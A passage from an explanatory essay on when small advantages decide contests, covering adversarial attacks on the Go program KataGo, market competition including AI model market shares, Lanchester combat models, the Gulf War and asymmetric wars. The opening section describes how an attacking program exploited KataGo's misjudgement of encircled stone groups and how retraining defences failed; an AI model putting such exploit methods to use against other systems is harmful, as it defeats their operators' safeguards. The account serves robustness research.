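Leela wins from behind because it has learned what mistakes people make. Learning an opponent's mistakes can also let a much weaker player beat a much stronger one with no handicap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat the Go program KataGo. The attacking program played only against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned whatever worked. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at settings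 well above the level of the best human players, but it lost to human amateurs.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the program's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring of KataGo stones around them. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe when it is not, and by the time the search finds the danger, it is too late to save the ring. KataGo usually loses the game after losing the ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

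These results don't fit on a single rating scale, because amateurs beat the attacking program, the attacking program beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. KataGo lost despite its enormous advantage in ordinary skill because almost none of that skill applied to the positions that decided the games. In handicap chess, by contrast, Leela is the better player in nearly every position, and only the starting material favours its opponent.

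The attackers also had advantages that an opponent seldom has. They could play as many practice games as they liked against a program that never learned from its defeats, and they had a copy of its network. A human grandmaster who lost the same way three times would probably change plans. Leela's developers have only a model of the average human player, although one of them has suggested borrowing the search method used in the attack on KataGo. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that Leela could improve by studying each opponent's past games, which would give it some of the knowledge of its opponent that the attackers had.

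KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others by training a new attacking program against each. The attackers won 91% of games against the version trained with the added positions, 81% against a version that had been through several rounds of attack and retraining, and 78% against a program with a different type of neural network, which the researchers trained from scratch.

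Some of the defences stopped the original attack, but most of the successful new attacks were still variations on surrounding a ring of stones. Retraining had taught the programs to recognise particular examples of the danger but not the general rule, which a human player can learn from a short explanation.

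## Do small advantages decide competition in markets?

Buyers determine who wins in a market, unlike in chess and Go, where the rules do, and buyers can divide their money among several sellers. A company with a slightly worse product may lose a few customers or nearly all of them, depending on how easily they switch.

### Identical goods and loyal customers

Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations sell the same fuel. If drivers always choose the cheaper one, a station that charges a cent less gets all the business. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described this kind of competition in 1883. Each station undercuts the other until one of them can't go lower without losing money. If a tank of fuel costs one station $95 and the other $100, the first can charge just under $100 and serve every driver. Even a tiny cost advantage therefore decides who makes the sales. But the winner earns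 only about $5 a tank, because its rival could undercut any price above $100.

Two hairdressers at the same crossroads would compete differently, because some people prefer one and some the other. Economists often describe such choices with the logit model. Each buyer scores each product on its price and quality, adds a personal taste that varies at random from buyer to buyer, and picks the highest score. If two products differ only in price, the first one's share of sales is

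s = (1/p₁)^m / ((1/p₁)^m + (1/p₂)^m)

This is Tullock's contest formula again, with a low price in place of resources. The steepness m measures how readily buyers switch. The table shows what happens when one of two equally good products costs 5% less. The last column shows the share of the price each seller keeps as profit if both have the same costs and set the most profitable price.

| Steepness m | Share of the seller that is 5% cheaper | Profit margin of two equal sellers |
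|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 40% |
| 20 | 74% | 10% |
| 50 | 93% | 4% |
| Unlimited (Bertrand) | 100% | 0% |

A seller that raises its price by 1% earns an extra 1% of the price on each sale but loses about m(1 − s)% of its sales, and each lost sale costs it the whole margin. At the most profitable price, the gain and the loss are equal, so the margin is 1/(m(1 − s)) of the price.

Low switching also protects inefficient sellers. At m = 5, two equal sellers charging $100 have costs of $60, so a competitor whose costs are 5% higher, at $63, could charge the same price and still make $37 on each sale. At m = 50 the sellers' costs are $96, and a competitor whose costs are 5% higher, at $100.80, would lose money on every sale at that price.

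Using a small edge to cut prices can even reduce profit. Take two sellers who each charge $100, have costs of $80 and hold half the market. If one cuts its price to $95, its profit per sale falls by a quarter, so it needs two-thirds of the market to match its earlier profit. That takes an m of about 13.5. At m = 5 it would get only 56% of the market, and its total profit would fall by 15%.

### Weak factories that survive

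In most industries that economists have measured, inefficient producers survive alongside efficient ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) compares factories within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. On average, the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the one at the 10th percentile. Studies of China and India found ratios of more than five. A factory typically keeps 60 to 80% of its productivity lead or deficit from one year to the next.

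If prices fell in proportion to productivity, the better factory would sell 26 times as much as the worse one even at a steepness of 5. So buyers must care about much more than price, or the better factories must keep much of their advantage as profit.

Ready-mixed concrete is a good test of whether switching explains this. Concrete varies little between plants, but it is so expensive to transport that builders can only buy from plants nearby. In a city with many plants, a builder can easily leave an inefficient one. Syverson (2012) recounts in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* that areas with denser construction have a smaller spread in productivity between plants, and a higher average and minimum. He compared areas by construction activity rather than number of plants because good plants might attract competitors, but they are unlikely to attract construction, since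 concrete is a small part of the cost of a building.

Across 443 manufacturing industries, producers differed less in productivity where buyers could more easily replace one producer's goods with another's. But when competition increases, some weak producers improve instead of closing. American iron ore mines had little foreign competition, and so little pressure to improve, until about 1980, when Brazilian ore became as cheap in the Great Lakes region as ore from Minnesota. The American mines had produced about two tons per worker-hour for decades. By 1985 they produced four, mostly because they dropped work rules that had kept managers from moving workers between tasks.

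An advantage in demand can matter more than one in efficiency. Syverson and two colleagues studied near-identical goods, such as cardboard boxes, white bread and sugar, because they could measure the physical quantity each factory made. A shift in demand for a factory's goods affected its chance of survival four times as much as an equal shift in its physical productivity. New factories were slightly more efficient than old ones but sold far less, and their sales caught up slowly, mainly through investment in finding customers. In the logit model, established producers have a large advantage in the part of the score that doesn't depend on price.

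### Races won by millionths of a second

In some financial markets, a small advantage decides the outcome as completely as it does for Bertrand's petrol stations. When the price of a share changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on another for an instant. Trading firms race to take those offers, while the firms that posted them race to cancel. The exchange handles messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins and the others get nothing.

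Ordinary market data leave out failed attempts to trade. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about its 350 largest companies over nine weeks in 2015, including the failed attempts. It found an average of 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest companies. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about a fifth of trading in those companies' shares.

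Six firms won 82% of the races. The average prize was only about £2, and about 20% of winners were losing money on the trade one second later. But by one estimate, these prizes add up to around $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide.

The same six firms also accounted for 87% of the losses, so they were mostly racing each other. A fast firm nearly always beats a slow one, but each fast firm wins only some of its races. In about 4% of races, the loser's message reached the exchange slightly before the winner's, but small random delays in the exchange's computers reversed the order.

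A tiny lead can decide these races because the exchange processes orders one at a time as they arrive. If it instead collected orders for a fraction of a second and processed them together, a lead of a few microseconds would almost never matter, and traders would have to compete on price. The researchers estimate that removing the races would lower investors' trading costs by 17%.

### A forecaster who is right 50.75% of the time

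Other investors have a very small edge and rely on making many trades. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the investment firm Renaissance Technologies, who said the firm was right 50.75% of the time and that you could make billions that way.

In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold gave a rule for how much such an edge is worth, which he called the fundamental law of active management:

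IR = IC · √N

N is the number of independent bets a year, and IC is the correlation between the investor's forecasts and the outcomes. For bets that win or lose equal amounts, IC is 2p − 1, where p is the chance of being right. IR, the information ratio, is the investor's average yearly gain over the market divided by the typical variation in that gain. The formula applies the square-root law for repeated rounds to a year of investing.

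An investor who is right 50.75% of the time has an information coefficient (IC) of 0.015. With one such bet on each of 250 trading days, the investor has an information ratio (IR) of about 0.24 and beats the market in 59% of years. With 10,000 bets a year, the IR is 1.5 and the investor beats the market in 93% of years. With 40,000, the investor almost always does. A rival who is right 55% of the time but makes only 100 bets a year has an IR of 1, so the less accurate investor who makes 10,000 bets has steadier profits.

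The bets have to be independent, which is hard to arrange because many shares rise and fall together. If every pair of bets has a correlation of just 0.001, then any number of bets is equivalent to no more than 1,000 independent ones. So the IR can't exceed 0.47, and the investor beats the market in at most 68% of years.

Trading costs matter even more. If each bet wins or loses 1% of the stake, an investor who is right 50.75% of the time earns an average of 0.015% of the stake per bet before costs. If trading costs 0.02% of the stake per bet, the investor loses money on average and would have a losing year 84% of the time when making 40,000 bets a year.

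### Small differences in talent, large differences in pay

The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) how small differences in talent can produce large differences in income. His argument requires two conditions. First, lesser talent must be a poor substitute for greater talent, as several mediocre concerts don't add up to one excellent one. Second, one person must be able to serve a large market at little extra cost, as a singer can with a recording. Listeners who once had to hear a local singer can then all buy a slightly better singer's recording.

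For chief executives, a larger firm has the same effect as a larger audience. In the model in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Gabaix and Landier, 2008), a chief executive's talent raises a firm's value by a percentage, so the same talent is worth more dollars in a larger firm. The largest firms therefore outbid the others for the best managers. From the size of American companies and the pay of their chief executives, Gabaix and Landier inferred that replacing the 250th best chief executive with the best would raise the company's value by only 0.016%. But that is $16 million for a company worth $100 billion, and the best chief executive earns over 500% more than the 250th.

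Nobody has measured the talent gap directly. The 0.016% is what it would have to be if competition between firms set the pay. Other economists think executives have too much influence over their own pay, in which case the true gap could be even smaller. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat later tested the model on the years from 2004 to 2011 in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*. When firm values fell by 17% in the financial crisis, executive pay fell by 28%, and when values then rose by 19%, pay rose by 22%. This supports the link between pay and firm size but gives little information about how talented the executives were.

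In the market for managers, a small advantage in skill can greatly increase pay but has little effect on company results. A firm that hires the 250th best manager loses almost nothing compared with one that hires the best.

Sales can become concentrated, just as pay can. David Autor and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, found that the largest firms' share of sales had grown in many American industries, and that workers' share of income had fallen most where concentration rose most. They suggest that globalisation and new technology made buyers more sensitive to price and quality (a higher m), which moved sales to the most productive firms. Retail fits this account, since research described by Syverson found that nearly all productivity growth in American retailing came from national chains replacing less efficient single shops. But a large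 chain may also get lower prices from its suppliers, so buyers' response to a small edge in efficiency may not explain all of its success.

### Do better AI models win the market?

Much of the evidence on how buyers choose AI models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of text. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated a logit model of the market using OpenRouter data from 2024 to 2026. They combined many test scores into one measure of capability and found that a lead of one standard deviation multiplies an AI model's market share by about 15.

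One standard deviation is a large lead, about as much as the average capability of the models in use grew in a year. The table shows the estimated market split between two equally priced models.

| Lead in capability | Roughly equal to | Share of the better of two models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | 5 weeks of progress | 57% |
| 0.25 | 3 months | 66% |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 80% |
| 1 | 1 year | 94% |

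A lead of a few weeks therefore helps but doesn't decide the outcome, while a lead of a year nearly does. The leader's share is smaller when there are more competitors. If ten models were equal and one of them gained a three-month lead, its share would rise from 10% to 18%.

The value of a lead also depends on the task. In programming, which makes up about half of the use that OpenRouter classifies, a three-month lead over a single rival would give the leader 68% of the market. In trivia the share would be about 53%, though that estimate is very uncertain. A mistake by a programming agent may waste a long piece of work, while a wrong trivia answer does little harm.

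Price matters less than capability. Zhang and colleagues put the steepness for price at about 0.7, so a model that is 5% cheaper than an equally good rival would get 50.9% of the market instead of 50%. That estimate is probably too low, because with a steepness below 1, any company could increase its profit just by raising its price. Models with strengths that test scores miss also tend to cost more, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) used data from OpenRouter and Microsoft to estimate that a 1% price cut raises use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, found that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5 to 0.7% more use, but it compared different models without adjusting for their quality. Even at the highest of these estimates, a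 5% price edge would move only one or two customers in a hundred.

Buyers kept using a model that was neither the cheapest nor the best on tests. Fradkin (2025) noted in *Demand for LLMs* that demand for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet held up in early 2025, even though it cost $3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On one programming test, Claude scored 60.4% and Gemini 72.9%. Many apps used several models at once, which suggests that the models were good at different things. Buyers may also have chosen Claude for qualities the tests didn't measure, or because their programming tools worked better with it.

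Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest thing in AI to cheap identical goods, since many companies can sell the same model. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90% less than closed models of equal intelligence. Their share of tokens still stayed below 30%, according to a passage from the study that the blogger whoisnnamdi quotes in *Tokens Aren't Fungible*.

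The closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI received 64% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025 and 62% a year later, but only 23% in July 2026, according to Taboga (2026) in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*. Use of these models still grew nearly fortyfold over those 18 months, because total use on OpenRouter grew more than a hundredfold.

A falling share of tokens doesn't necessarily mean a falling share of revenue. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. If those prices still held and all the other tokens went to open models, the four companies' 23% of tokens would bring in about 70% of the revenue. Prices have certainly changed since then, so this only shows how much the two shares can differ.

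OpenRouter's customers are also unusually willing to switch. Few are large companies with negotiated contracts or people who use chatbots directly. The chatbot market looks more concentrated, though the size of the lead depends on the measure. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) shows OpenAI's ChatGPT far ahead in a comparison of visits to six chatbots in September 2026. But in June, Hale (2026) reported in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* that ChatGPT had lost its majority. The research firm Sensor Tower put its share at 46.4%, Gemini's at 27.7% and Claude's at 10.3%, according to Monavista Daily's *ChatGPT потерял половину рынка из-за Gemini и Claude* (2026). Those shares are based on numbers of users, so someone who uses two chatbots counts for both. Many people apparently have a second chatbot but still use ChatGPT for most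 of their questions. Habit is a likely reason, since several companies' models get similar test scores.

Share prices show which companies investors think are most exposed to a better rival model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Within days, shares in Zhipu AI, whose model had been the highest-scoring open one, fell by 35%, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell by 17%. Futures linked to the value of OpenAI fell by 5% and those linked to Anthropic by 2%. Taboga argues that Zhipu and MiniMax lost more because they sold mainly models, while the American companies also had products, customers and computing capacity that a better rival model doesn't replace. Alibaba and Tencent, which have their own models and many other businesses, lost only about 1%. Other news, including renewed fighting between the United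 States and Iran, also moved markets in those days, so the figures fit his explanation but can't prove it.

### A large reward without the power to exclude

A seller can win most of a market and still be unable to keep rivals out. The cheaper petrol station in Bertrand's example serves every driver, but loses them all if it raises its price above its rival's costs. A trading firm has to win its races again every day. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's argument that concentration is not a reliable measure of market power, because buyers may be choosing the more efficient firms. A better test of market power is whether the leader could raise its price or let its product get worse without losing its customers.

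Leading AI models have mostly failed this test on OpenRouter. Zhang and colleagues found that a top model's share of revenue halves within 12 weeks of its early growth and falls by 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies take about four-fifths of what it loses. In early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of the revenue from paid models. It lost three-quarters of that share within four weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out at the same price. Fradkin saw no obvious change in the use of rival models at the time, so Anthropic kept much of this business. A company can therefore stay ahead for longer than any of its models, but only by releasing better ones.

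Companies have more power over customers who would find it hard to leave. Taboga lists some things that make leaving hard, such as saved conversations, tools that a customer has set up for one model, and contracts that make the provider responsible for security and data. These protect established companies whose models are slightly worse and make it harder for new companies to compete. But some customers still switch. The startup Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to save several million dollars.

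The cost of training could exclude rivals more thoroughly. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can serve everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model costs a great deal, while serving another customer costs little, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. They expect strong competition among less capable models, which cost less to build.

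A small advantage can matter a great deal under these conditions. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion a year on training and share a market worth $4 billion, and running costs take half of sales. If they split the market evenly, both break even. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lead of about eight weeks of progress gives the better company 60% of sales. It then makes $200 million a year, while its rival loses the same amount. If the rival eventually gives up, the leader has the whole market, even if few buyers had switched before then.

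If the market doubled to $8 billion and training costs stayed the same, the weaker company would make a $600 million profit with its 40% share. Whether a modest lead drives out rivals depends on whether the market grows faster than the cost of competing in it. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical top model's first year, which helps explain why so many developers have stayed in business. But training costs have grown too, and investors have covered losses for years.

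*AI and the Economy* (2026) describes AI as both lowering barriers to entry and strengthening the leading firms. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is an example of both. It matched all but the best American models, but within days of its release Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscriptions because it couldn't meet demand. Some would-be subscribers presumably stayed with, or went back to, companies with more computers.

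## Do small advantages decide battles and wars?

A company with a slightly worse product usually keeps some customers, but an army with slightly fewer soldiers may end up with nothing, because every soldier it loses was also protecting the others. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester described this feedback in equations during the First World War. The equations imply that a modest edge in numbers nearly settles a large battle, yet much weaker states have often won wars.

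### Lanchester's square law

Suppose two forces of A and B soldiers face each other in the open, and everyone shoots at enemies they can see. Each soldier on the first side puts a enemies out of action per hour, and each soldier on the second side puts out b. The forces then shrink at the rates

dA/dt = −b·B and dB/dt = −a·A

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time and leaves a·A·dA = b·B·dB. Integrating both sides shows that the quantity

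a·A² − b·B²

stays the same throughout the battle. If it is positive, the first side wins.

If 1,000 soldiers face 900 who fight equally well, the larger force still has √(1,000² − 900²) = √190,000, or about 436, soldiers when the last of the 900 is dead. It began with 100 more soldiers than its enemy and lost about 564 while killing 900.

A force's strength grows with the square of its numbers because extra soldiers help in two ways. A force twice as large fires twice as many shots and spreads the enemy's shots over twice as many targets. A force half the size therefore needs four times the quality to match the larger one. Its soldiers could, for example, hit twice as often and be twice as hard to hit.

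By the same arithmetic, an army does better when it fights its enemy one part at a time. If the 1,000 fight two groups of 450, one after the other, they finish with 771 survivors instead of 436. If the 900 can fight the two halves of the larger army separately, they win with 557 left, so dividing the enemy this way outweighs a 10% advantage in numbers.

Lanchester's equations leave out luck, which can be added by treating each casualty as a random event that is more likely on the side facing more shooters. In this model, ten soldiers beat nine about two-thirds of the time, 100 beat 90 about 90% of the time, and 1,000 beat 900 more than 99.99% of the time. In the contest formula, the steepness m is about twice the square root of the number of soldiers on each side, so it is over 60 for armies of 1,000. This is the square-root law again, with each casualty as a round. Larger armies average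 out the luck of individual casualties, but not fog, surprise or a bad plan, which affect everyone at once.

### Missiles in place of bullets

Lanchester's armies wear each other down gradually. Modern warships fire missiles in salvos, and a few hits can sink a ship. Wayne Hughes, an American naval officer and analyst, built a model for this kind of fighting, which he set out in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat* (Hughes, 1995). If A ships fire at B ships, the second fleet loses

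(h·A − d·B) / k

ships, where h is the number of accurate missiles each attacker fires, d is the number each defender stops, and k is the number of hits that puts a ship out of action. Both fleets fire at once, so the same formula with A and B exchanged gives the first fleet's losses.

Suppose each ship can fire four accurate missiles and stop three, and one hit sinks a ship. If three ships fight three, each fleet fires 12 missiles and stops nine, so three get through on each side and sink every ship. If the first fleet has a fourth ship, it fires 16 missiles and the second fleet still stops only nine, so seven get through, more than enough to sink three ships. The first fleet can now stop all 12 missiles fired at it, so it wins without losing a ship.

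The table shows the survivors of a fleet of 12 such ships after it has destroyed a smaller fleet, under both models.

| Smaller fleet | Survivors out of 12, salvo model | Survivors out of 12, Lanchester's law |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ships | 12 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 8 | 6.6 |
| 11 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Small differences in quality can matter just as much. With three ships on each side, a fleet whose ships each stop four missiles instead of three loses nothing and sinks all its opponents. A fleet of the original ships does the same if it fires first, because it sinks the others before they can fire back. Better ships don't easily make up for smaller numbers, though. If each ship in one fleet fires twice as many missiles, stops twice as many and survives twice as many hits, but the other fleet has twice as many ships, both fleets lose the same fraction of their strength.

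Hughes thought this changed naval tactics. The Center for Maritime Strategy quotes his view that one ship with anti-ship missiles might put several enemy ships out of action. Since nobody knows in advance where ships will fight, he proposed comparing fleets of equal cost by dividing the fraction of the enemy fleet each would destroy by the fraction of its own fleet it would lose.

Chance makes these battles less predictable than the arithmetic suggests. Armstrong's *A Stochastic Salvo Model for Naval Surface Combat* found that adding chance changes the average number of surviving ships little, but that the average can be highly misleading about how a battle is likely to end. Suppose that in the three-against-three battle, each of a side's 12 missiles has a one-in-four chance of getting through, and each one that does sinks a different ship. Each side still averages three hits, but both fleets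 are wiped out in only 37% of battles. In another 48%, luck alone leaves one of the two equal fleets with no ships and the other with at least one.

### The battle of 73 Easting

The 1991 Gulf War is the best-known modern case of an advantage that seemed decisive. An American-led coalition of 795,000 troops destroyed an Iraqi army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 people. The political scientist Stephen Biddle points out in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that this is fewer than one death per 3,000 soldiers, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. No published forecast of the coalition's losses had come within a factor of three, and most were more than ten times too high.

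Biddle studied the Battle of 73 Easting in detail. On 26 February an American armoured cavalry regiment drove through a sandstorm into the prepared positions of a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best force. One troop of 9 tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In all, the Americans destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one of their own 68 to Iraqi fire.

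By Lanchester's law, each American vehicle would have had to be about 95 times as effective as each Iraqi one to produce that result. Biddle doubts that better equipment is enough to explain this. The Marines fought with tanks from the 1960s and lost fewer than the Army, which had modern ones. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with modern tanks nearly always lose practice battles to a highly trained opposing force that imitates older Soviet equipment. The Iraqis had not given up either. Those at 73 Easting shot back and counterattacked, and about 2,000 Iraqi tanks had survived the bombing that preceded the ground war.

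He blames Iraqi mistakes combined with American technology. The Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them in. The piles stopped no shells and marked each tank's position on a flat desert, where American crews could find it through the storm with thermal sights. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of air attack, Iraqi crews had learned to leave their tanks and take shelter when explosions began, so many tanks were empty when the American tanks arrived.

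The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built a computer simulation of the battle, and Biddle used it to rerun the fight with the errors or the technology removed.

| American advantages | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Exposed positions, no warning (as in the real battle) | 2 |
| The same | No warning | 5 |
| The same | Exposed positions | about 2 |
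| The same | Neither | almost 50 |
| Control of the air only | Both | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Exposed positions | 39 |
| Neither | Both | 40 |

Against the full set of American technology, the Iraqis gained almost nothing by correcting only one of their two mistakes, because the other was enough to lose the battle. When the Americans had no thermal sights, correcting one mistake more than doubled American losses. Better weapons on one side thus reduced the other side's error tolerance almost to zero. The weapons had much less effect against a defender who made neither mistake. That defender lost only about 30 vehicles in the simulation, compared with 86 in the version closest to the real battle.

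The Americans needed skill as well as technology. In another run, the Iraqis made both mistakes, but the American column arrived strung out instead of in formation and lost more than 25 vehicles.

Biddle concludes from this that advanced weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but make little difference between equally skilled ones. If he is right, the value of a lead in technology depends heavily on the opponent, so no single number can describe how much a small advantage affects the outcome of a modern battle.

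### What Biddle's critics objected to

Four analysts published replies, which Biddle answered in detail in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997). According to Biddle, Daryl Press argued that the coalition would have won lopsidedly with either its skill or its technology alone. To show that skill was enough, Press cited a battle at the Burqan oil field, where lightly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi attack without loss. To show that technology was enough, he cited a battle at Wadi Al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired at American ones from close range and mostly could not pierce their armour.

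Biddle replied that the Marines at Burqan were defending, which is easier than attacking a prepared position. At Wadi Al Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored between 4 and 11 hits in total, so this was hardly a skilled defence. They still knocked out four American tanks by hitting the thinner armour on the sides and rear.

The two men disagree largely because they were explaining different things. Press wanted to know why the war was one-sided, while Biddle wanted to know why coalition losses were a tenth of what even the most successful earlier attackers had suffered. They could both be right if the coalition would still have won easily with older tanks but lost many more people.

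Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts attributed the result to the coalition's better knowledge of what was happening on the battlefield, and they objected that Biddle had built a theory on a simulation of one short battle. Biddle answered that the simulation took up about eight of his 40 pages and that he had also tested his argument against the rest of the war. The objection still partly applies to the table above. The simulated Iraqis had American levels of skill in everything except the two errors, and no real army has only those two faults. The table is better evidence that errors interact than of how many vehicles either side would have lost.

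The remaining critic, Thomas Keaney, put more weight on air power, which Biddle said mattered mostly because it kept Iraqi crews out of their tanks.

### Cover and dispersion

Lanchester's square law assumes that soldiers can see their targets. If they can't, they have to fire into an area, and each shot is more likely to hit someone when more enemies are there. Both sides' losses are then proportional to the product of the armies' sizes, A·B, and a·A − b·B stays constant. A force of 1,000 still beats 900 of equal quality, but it finishes with 100 survivors instead of 436. An army half the size of its opponent needs twice the quality to match it, instead of four times. So an army that hides and spreads out may still lose the battle, but the winner loses about one soldier for each one it kills.

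This is close to the main argument of Biddle's later book, *Military Power* (2004). He argues that by 1914 firepower had become so deadly that troops who moved together in the open could not survive, and that armies have since relied on a set of techniques he calls the modern system. Small units move independently from cover to cover while other troops and artillery keep the enemy's heads down. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and hold reserves back. An army that can use this system is largely safe from better weapons, while one that can't is exposed to their full effect. Many armies can't use it, because it is complicated and officers have to trust small groups of soldiers to act on their own.

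According to the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation*, a review of Biddle's book, Biddle chose test cases that seemed to favour the theory that numbers and technology decide battles. One was Operation Goodwood in July 1944, when the British attacked a German defence in Normandy with over 1,000 tanks and heavy bomber support but failed to break through. The defenders' depth and reserves offset the very large British advantage in material.

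The book also reports that the usual measures of national strength, such as population, economic output and military spending, predict who wins wars no better than a coin toss. IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes a study that gives one reason money translates poorly into victories. In more than 200 battles between 1970 and 2020, states dependent on oil and gas income consistently suffered more casualties than their opponents, even when they were richer and spent more per soldier. The study attributes this to oil income raising wages and weakening the industries and workforce that armies draw on. If that is right, these states have trouble turning resources into skill, and skill also separated the Hex and Connect Four programs.

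### Wars won by the weaker side

The political scientist Arreguin-Toft, in *How the Weak Win Wars*, collected 200 wars fought between 1800 and 2003 in which one side was far stronger. To measure strength, he multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the result for the stronger side because great powers have commitments elsewhere. He included a war only if the stronger side's halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's.

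The weaker side won 28.5% of these wars. Its share rose from 12% in the first half of the nineteenth century to 21% in the second, then to 35% between 1900 and 1949 and 51% between 1950 and 1999.

Even after the halving, a fivefold lead on this measure can come from having only 3.2 times the population and 3.2 times the troops. Winning 71.5% of the time with such a lead still implies a steepness of about 0.8 or less, which is lower than the value for training compute in Hex and far below the 60 that Lanchester's law gives for a battle between armies of 1,000. For 1950 to 1999 the steepness is about zero.

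These figures understate how useful power is, for two reasons. A weak state that expects to lose often gives in without fighting, so the list overrepresents wars in which the weaker side saw a chance of winning. And the stronger side usually wanted something less than the enemy's total destruction, such as keeping a colony or a friendly government, so it could accept stopping.

Arreguin-Toft thinks strategy explains most of the pattern. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's forces in battle, and an indirect one, such as guerrilla war, avoids battle and wears down the enemy's willingness to continue. In a summary by the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences, strong states won 76% of wars in which both sides took the same approach, but weak states won 63% of those in which the approaches differed. The mismatched wars also lasted much longer, so the stronger side's costs had more time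 to build up. The 63% figure rests on only 22 wars, according to the French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture « How the Weak Win Wars »*, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Weak states may also adopt guerrilla war when the terrain and the population favour it, in which case some of the success attributed to strategy is due to those circumstances.

Andrew Mack argued in a 1975 article that the weaker side usually cares more, because it is fighting for survival. Arreguin-Toft objects that this can explain why strong states lose but not why they have lost more often over time. He also considers the explanations that weak states have acquired better weapons and that democracies are too squeamish to win such wars.

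States that start wars presumably expect to gain from them, but they are often wrong. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the initiator won 55% of 79 large wars between states from 1815 to 1991, but only 33% of the 23 fought after 1945. They suspect that miscalculation has become more common.

*Deficiency of Disparity* looks at three wars in which an outmatched power won or forced a stalemate: Japan's war with Russia in 1904–05, the recent war in Afghanistan, and Ukraine. In each, the stronger state could not bring most of its strength to the war zone. Russia, for example, had to supply its army in Manchuria by a single railway thousands of kilometres long.

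### Ukraine

Before the invasion of February 2022, Russia had more than three times Ukraine's population and about nine times its economic output. Many governments expected Kyiv to fall within days. The historian Phillips O'Brien, whose book The Bulwark discusses in *Why War Still Surprises*, thinks such mistakes come from treating power as a quantity one can add up and compare. By his standards, Russia was an economically weak and corrupt state that people wrongly took for a great power.

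Nearly five years later, neither side can break through. Between February 2024 and January 2026, Russian troops advanced just under 50 kilometres, from Avdiivka to Pokrovsk. They averaged about 70 metres a day, slower than the Allies at the Somme in 1916, according to *Russia-Ukraine War in 10 Charts* by CSIS, a Washington research centre. At that rate, another 100 kilometres would take almost four years.

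CSIS's *Russian Blood and Treasure* estimates that Russia had suffered as many as 1.4 million casualties by June 2026, including up to 450,000 deaths. NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* reports the centre's estimate for Ukraine of 525,000 to 625,000 casualties and 125,000 to 150,000 deaths. Both governments have reasons to distort the figures, so the estimates are rough. If they are about right, Ukraine has lost fewer people in total but a similar or larger share of its population.

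Russia also lost about 400 square kilometres more than it gained in April and May 2026. By the end of November it had lost more ground than it took for six weeks in a row, and Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, estimated an 80 to 95% chance that its autumn offensive in the Donbas had run out of strength. Ukraine's successes are small too. Soldiers who took part in Operation Vivaldi credit a new tactic that they won't describe, but Meduza's *Why neither Russia nor Ukraine can turn the tide of the war* (2026) found nothing new in the videos, which show small groups slipping through Russian lines after months of wearing down the defence, and an advance of 10 to 15 kilometres.

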